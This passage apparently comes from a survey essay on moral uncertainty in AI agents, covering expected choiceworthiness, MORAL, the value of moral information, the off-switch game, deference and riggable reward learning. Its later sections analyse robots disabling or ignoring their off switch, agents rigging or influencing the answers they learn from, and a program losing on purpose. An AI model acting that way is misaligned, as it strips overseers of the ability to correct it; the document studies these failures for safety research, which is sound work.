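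An agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness makes this trade without negotiation. In the first decision it sides with theory 2, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.6 × 1. In the second it sides with theory 1, even if the intuition supported theory 2, because a third of 10 is more than two thirds of 1. No initial weights can explain the choices of the agent that follows its favourite theory. Its first choice requires theory 1 to have at least ten times the weight of theory 2. If the intuition supports theory 2, its second choice requires theory 2 to have started with at least 3.3 times the weight of theory 1.

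### Fixed weights over whole policies

The weights at each step can move while the weights over whole policies stay fixed. In the trolley case with ten people, a policy can now say what to do after each possible intuition about pushing. These are the expected scores of three such policies:

| Policy | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
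| Always switch | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Switch if pushing seems wrong, otherwise push | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

A policy's score under each theory uses that theory's probabilities. Under utilitarianism, pushing seems wrong with probability 0.3, so the third policy scores 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × (−1) = −1.3. Under deontology, the probability is 0.9, so the policy scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−4) = −1.3. Of the nine possible policies without lotteries, this one has the highest average score at the initial weights of 0.5 each.

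An agent that chose the third policy before consulting its intuition would never need to change those weights, yet it would act exactly like an agent that waited for the intuition and then averaged using its updated credences. The first line of the five-line proof still holds, but the merged expectation in the third line doesn't. If a designer averaged the two predictions and assumed that pushing has a 60% chance of seeming wrong whichever theory is true, the intuition would look uninformative, and the agent would always switch.

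A designer can still write down a single reward by adding the current credences $c$ to the state:

$$R(c,s,a,s') = \sum_i c_i\,W_i(s,a,s').$$

An ordinary algorithm can maximize this reward if its model of the world includes how observations change $c$. The reward function never changes, but the weights inside it do. The agent uses a fixed linear weighting of the expected returns of complete policies, but not of the rewards at each step. With the same initial credences and scales, its weights on expected returns are the same in every decision problem.

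### Programs whose weights can change

Ecoffet and Lehman's agents can act on new credences without retraining, but they can't learn them. Credences stay fixed throughout each training episode, so an agent never learns to plan for evidence that may arrive partway through. Under variance voting, the weights may also change by a different amount than the theorem requires, because the spreads can change along with the credences.

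Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, built a program that does revise its weights as it learns. It works in two stages. In the first, it infers a reward function from each of several sets of demonstrations, and the designer can add a ready-made reward for the agent's main task. In the second, it learns how to weight these rewards by repeating three steps:

1. Train the policy on the weighted sum of rewards, using the average of all the weightings it considers possible.
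2. Show an expert two examples of the agent's behaviour and ask which is better.
3. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of weightings that predicted the answer.

The program assumes that an expert with weights $\mathbf w$ prefers behaviour with total rewards $\mathbf r_1$ to behaviour with total rewards $\mathbf r_2$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r_1}}{e^{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r_1}+e^{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r_2}}.$$

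Suppose the only candidate weightings are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and they start out equally probable. If the expert prefers behaviour worth (2, 0) to behaviour worth (0, 2), the first weighting's probability rises to about 0.77, and the average weight on the first reward rises from 0.5 to 0.66. Training on the average weighting loses nothing at that moment, by the same argument as the mean-reward theorem.

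In one test, an agent trained with MORAL had 75 time steps to rescue six people and operate a fire extinguisher. A simulated expert preferred whichever behaviour saved more people and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained with a standard method that learns one reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent about 12 steps there, even with 1,000 comparisons. MORAL had an advantage, however, because it was also given 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and a ready-made reward for using the extinguisher.

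The program and a morally uncertain agent learn different things. The program assigns probabilities to the weightings the expert might be using, and all the rewards in the expert's weighting count. Once it has identified that weighting, it becomes an ordinary agent with fixed importance weights. A morally uncertain agent that keeps receiving good evidence instead ends up with nearly all its weight on one theory.

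The weights also can't reverse a ranking that all the rewards share. Peschl and colleagues trained two rewards on demonstrators who had different aims but both avoided breaking vases. They then had the simulated expert always prefer the behaviour that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because no nonnegative weighting of the two rewards favoured breaking them.

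### Weights that depend on the option

Szabo and Modgil's method adjusts the credences separately for each action, so it loses this protection. One of their two formulas looks like Bayes' rule because it multiplies each credence by a number between 0 and 1 and rescales the results to sum to one. But the number measures how reliable a theory's evaluation of a particular action is in the present context, and does not depend on what the theory predicted.

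In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. It has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which requires calculating the consequences of each act, and 40% in two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where they exist and calculation otherwise. Because the robot has little computing power, any evaluation that depends on calculation gets a reliability of 0.1. The two-level theory's evaluation of the right room comes from a rule about saving lives, so it is the only one with a reliability of 1.

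| | Left room: score | Left room: credence | Right room: score | Right room: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories rank the left room higher, yet the robot goes to the right room. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an agent to rank one option above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that the expected-choiceworthiness rule can violate the principle under either of their formulas.

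They argue that the violation is acceptable because it is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses in the combined data. They cite admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that admitted few people. The comparison doesn't justify the robot's choice, because the probability that a moral theory is true doesn't depend on which room the robot enters, whereas the proportion of women among applicants did depend on the department. Whichever of the two theories is true, the robot loses one unit by going right.

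The result also depends on the theories' arbitrary zero points, which don't matter when the credences are the same for every option. Subtracting 3 from both scores the two-level theory assigns leaves the theory unchanged, but the averages become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot now goes left.

Szabo and Modgil are right that a robot should distrust a calculation it has no time to do properly. But that doubt is about the facts, such as how long a blockade of the country will keep insulin scarce, so the robot can include it in the scores. If the insulin may turn out not to be needed, saving it is worth less than 4 on the two-level theory. If it is worth less than 3, the theories no longer agree, and the robot can go to the patient without overruling both.

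## The value of moral information

An agent that revises its credences in response to evidence can also seek evidence out. As the trolley case showed, a morally uncertain agent has a reason to give something up to learn which theory is right, but an agent with frozen weights, which no observation can change, has no such reason.

Suppose two theories are equally credible, and three options have values of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) under them. The first two options average 5 and the third, a compromise, averages 6, so an uncertain agent and an agent with fixed equal weights would both choose the third. Before choosing, each agent can conduct an inquiry that reveals the true theory but lowers the value of every option by 1 under both theories.

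| Plan | If theory 1 is true | If theory 2 is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Inquire, then take the true theory's favourite | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Inquire, then take the compromise anyway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The uncertain agent inquires and gets a score of 9. The agent with frozen weights would choose the compromise whatever the inquiry revealed, so inquiring would only lower its score from 6 to 5. Inquiry wouldn't help under other frozen weights either, since the result can't change which option has the highest weighted sum.

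As with the policies about pushing, fixed weights on the expected returns of whole plans would still select the plan to inquire, because it is worth 9 on both theories.

Suppose the result is right only with probability $q$, whichever theory is true. After seeing it, the agent has credence $q$ in the theory it supports, and the option that is best according to that theory is worth $10q$. Inquiring and following the result is therefore worth $10q - 1$, which exceeds the compromise's value of 6 only if $q$ is above 0.7. If $q$ is between 0.6 and 0.7, following the result would be better than compromising, but by less than the 1 lost by inquiring. If $q$ is below 0.6, the compromise is best after either result, so inquiring would have no value even if nothing were lost by it.

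In general, let $EC(a\mid o)$ be the expected choiceworthiness of option $a$ after observation $o$. Then

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a EC(a\mid o)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_o P(o)\,EC(a\mid o) \;=\; \max_a EC(a).$$

The left side is the value of choosing after the observation, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. Whatever the agent observes, the best option is then at least as good as the one it would have chosen without looking, so the average over possible observations is at least as high. The inequality is strict when no single option is best after every possible observation. This assumes that the observation is free, that it doesn't change the options or the theories' scales, and that the agent updates its credences by Bayes' rule and acts on them.

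### What moral inquiry might be worth

MacAskill and colleagues apply this reasoning to moral research in a chapter that draws on MacAskill's doctoral thesis. In their main example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give. For every $100, one charity can provide an extra year of healthy human life by distributing bed nets, and another can keep 3,800 laying hens out of cages for a year. She is 99% sure that keeping hens out of cages has no value, and has 1% credence that keeping one hen out of a cage for a year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year.

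On these numbers, the nets are worth 100,000 human years and the hen campaign an expected 38,000, so she funds the nets. If she learned that the hens matter, she would fund the campaign instead and gain 3.7 million years. She thinks there is a 1% chance that they matter, so perfect information is worth 37,000 years. Providing that many years with nets would cost $3.7 million. If the research money comes out of a fixed budget, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of that budget on it.

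Moral philosophy doesn't provide perfect information, so MacAskill and colleagues repeat the calculation for a leader who consults the philosophical literature and expects its arguments, on balance, to support the correct view only some of the time.

| Chance that the balance of argument is right | Credence that hens matter, if the arguments favour it | Value of consulting the literature |
|---|---|---|
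| 100% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 2.3% | nothing |

The value disappears at 70% because the campaign is better than the nets only if her credence that hens matter exceeds 100,000/3,800,000, or about 2.6%. Starting from 1%, she can reach that level only if the literature is at least about 73% reliable.

In another example, a student is choosing between becoming a lawyer, which would let her improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each, and becoming an aid worker, which would let her save 100 strangers. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family count a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they count equally. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that she should be willing to spend a little over 16 years of a 40-year career studying ethics, if that would settle the question. They add that this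 is the most time she should be willing to spend, and that she might learn most of what she needs in a few years.

The figure of 16 years depends heavily on how the two theories compare. It assumes that her relatives matter equally on both theories, so strangers matter a hundred times more on the impartial theory than on the partial one. Suppose instead that strangers matter equally on both, and relatives matter a hundred times less on the impartial theory. Her credences and each theory's ranking of the careers stay the same, but becoming an aid worker would now gain her only about 93 units if the impartial theory is true, down from 9,340. The most time she should spend on study falls to about three and a half months. MacAskill and colleagues accept both kinds of comparison in a similar case about animals, where they treat the two versions as different theories. An agent therefore needs a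 scale for comparing theories before it can decide whether to inquire or how to act.

MacAskill and colleagues conclude that moral research is among the most important priorities of our time, and estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its annual economic output on it. Their conclusion depends on how reliable moral inquiry is, which is hard to measure because nobody has a list of moral truths to check philosophers' conclusions against. They suggest looking at how often past study has changed one's views, and how much better one's decisions seem as a result. Tarsney objects that such changes may show overconfidence instead of learning. MacAskill and colleagues reply that overconfidence also keeps people from changing their minds when they should, and that people who study moral philosophy meet more arguments than they otherwise would.

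The reply shows that study provides more material, but not that it brings people closer to the truth. An agent that overestimates how reliable its evidence is can do worse by inquiring. In the example with the compromise, suppose the agent thinks an inquiry is right 90% of the time when it is right only 55% of the time. If the agent follows the result, it gets an average of 4.5 after subtracting 1 for the inquiry, when it could have had 6 without inquiring.

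If the sceptic about moral evidence is right, $q$ is 0.5 and inquiry is worth nothing, so the uncertain agent never gives anything up to inquire and behaves just like the agent with frozen weights. Hänni and Popper, by contrast, think even guilt can be evidence. A theory on which animals matter might predict that someone who kills an animal will feel some guilt, while a theory on which they don't matter might predict none.

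### The off-switch game

An agent can get evidence more easily when it is uncertain about what a person wants, because the person can often tell it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that is trying to benefit a human but is unsure how good some act would be for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once stands for any way of getting around human oversight, such as disabling the switch.

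Suppose the robot's act is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth an average of 2. If the robot waits, and the human knows the value of the act, she allows it when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −6, for an average of 5. The robot therefore leaves the off switch alone, because her decision reveals whether the act's value is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a fully rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. They compare this result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

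A robot that replaced its uncertainty with the average reward would value the act at 2 and conclude that the switch could only interfere. The mean-reward theorem allows this replacement when there is nothing to learn.

The robot gains nothing by waiting if the human makes too many mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $5 - 8e$ on average, which is better than acting at once only if $e$ is below 37.5%. If the robot is 99% sure that the act is good, acting at once is worth 9.84, and waiting is better only if she errs less than about 0.6% of the time. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

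They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the act's value $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the human allows the act with probability $\pi(U)$, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the rate at which that probability rises with the act's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overrode it at random. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions respond strongly to the act's true value.

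In simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. A robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a human who communicates her preferences to the robot. If she is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

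### Learning while acting

The off-switch game is a small assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that the assistant doesn't know at first. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this approach with RLHF, which doesn't explicitly account for uncertainty about the user's goal.

The difference matters most when a program learns its reward in one phase and acts in another. Suppose such a program finishes asking questions with equal probabilities on two goals, and its designer then replaces them with the average reward. If it later faces options worth (1000, 0), (0, 1000) and (600, 600) under the two goals, it chooses the third and gets 600. An assistant that could still ask which goal is right would do so and get 999, even if asking reduces its reward by 1. The assistant can also skip the question when the answer wouldn't change its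 choice, as with (10, 8) and (6, 6).

Planning this way is difficult because the assistant has to consider every goal the person might have and everything it might learn later. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier studies mostly used small grid worlds with around ten possible reward settings or fewer. Its own environment has about $10^{400}$, which is too many to list.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games repeated over many rounds. The paper measures an assistant by its "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward the person and assistant earned and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight. The person's preferences can change from round to round. However, the assistant observes the reward after each round, whereas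 a morally uncertain agent never sees how choiceworthy its act was.

Asking for help is especially valuable when the agent can't undo its mistakes. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) study agents that ask for help to avoid irreparable errors. They prove that any algorithm that avoids such errors in their setting also earns high reward, meaning that its average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. A similar guarantee for a moral agent would require someone who can answer moral questions reliably, and a sceptic about moral evidence disputes that there is such a person.

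### When there is nothing left to learn

An agent that defers to people in order to learn from them loses that reason to defer once it has learned everything it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised against the approach of Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

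In the off-switch example, suppose the human errs 10% of the time. If the act is equally likely to be good or bad, waiting is worth 4.2 and acting at once is worth 2, so the robot waits. Once it has watched people long enough to be 99% sure that the act is good, waiting is worth 8.9 and acting at once is worth 9.84, so it ignores the switch.

The problem can arise even before the robot has learned anything. Suppose it could disable the switch, study people until it knew the act's value, and then decide, losing 0.5 in the process. That plan is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, more than the 4.2 it expects from waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their model, the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective, and they note that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable its switch and learn from those instead.

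One can reply that a robot whose probabilities are right does no harm on average by ignoring a human who is wrong more often than it is. The objection is much stronger when the true goal isn't among the goals the robot considers. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by a number, so a goal with probability zero stays at zero whatever the robot observes. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people which colour they like, but their answers will never make it doubt that it should make paperclips. Similarly, a morally uncertain agent that gives no credence to the true theory can't come to believe it by gathering moral information.

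An agent can also run out of evidence without becoming certain. Suppose its credences have settled at 0.55 and 0.45, and every further intuition would only repeat errors it already knows about. Among options worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), it chooses the compromise, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 6, compared with 5.5 and 4.5 for the others. If the scales are fixed and the other premises of the proof hold, its choices from then on will match those of a fixed linear weighting with weights 0.55 and 0.45. An assistant may never reach this point if its user keeps changing her mind, but a moral agent is more likely to, because the moral facts never change in Hänni and Popper's model.

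### Influencing the answer

An inquiry can be worse than useless if the agent controls its result. Stuart Armstrong described this danger in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which is about agents that update their own values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have. It represents the process as a rule that gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations.

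- The process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Otherwise it is riggable.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines which reward function is right, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment.

With $\mu$ standing for a possible environment, the second condition is

$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

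In their example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and treats the answer as settling which reward function is right. Becoming a banker is easy and gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor is hard and gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the total reward by 1 under either function.

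| Whom the child asks | Banker reward | Doctor reward | What the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The child asks the mother, although asking the father is better under both rewards. No fixed pair of positive weights on the two rewards would lead to that choice. The child weights the rewards differently for different options, as Szabo and Modgil's robot does when it chooses a room. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice that is certain to leave it worse off under every reward. They also prove that every riggable process would lead to such sacrifices if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

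They trained agents on a grid-world version of this example, in which each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the father is closer than the mother. An agent that asks nobody stays evenly split between the two rewards. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary learner with a "counterfactual" learner, whose reward is whatever the mother would say if the learner went to ask her.

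| What the parents will say | Ordinary learner's behaviour | Its own estimate | Its correct reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two independent, equally likely answers | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
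| The same answer, either one equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent gives up reward to get an answer it already knows. In the second, it refuses to ask because it knows it won't like the answer, which would be irrational if asking only provided information. The process in the third row is unriggable, since both parents are equally likely to say "banker", but it is still influenceable, because the agent can choose which parent's answer counts and the two answers may differ. The process is uninfluenceable only in the last row, where the ordinary learner does as well as the counterfactual one.

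Making a process unriggable is therefore not enough to ensure honest inquiry. Armstrong and colleagues give another example, in which a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program must try to win for that side. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the program makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

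Uninfluenceability restores honest inquiry. An agent that updates its credences in moral theories by Bayes' rule meets this condition if its actions can't change which theory is true. If it already knows that an adviser will defend utilitarianism, hearing the adviser do so gives it no new evidence, so its credences stay the same.

Credences that come from people are harder to protect from the agent's influence. If an agent took its credences from a future survey and treated the results as correct by definition, it would have a reason to persuade respondents of whichever theory is easiest to satisfy. The counterfactual remedy is to use the results the survey would have had if nobody had switched the agent on, but the designers would have to estimate those results. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A designer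 who wants to keep correcting an agent's credences may therefore give it a reason to influence the corrections.
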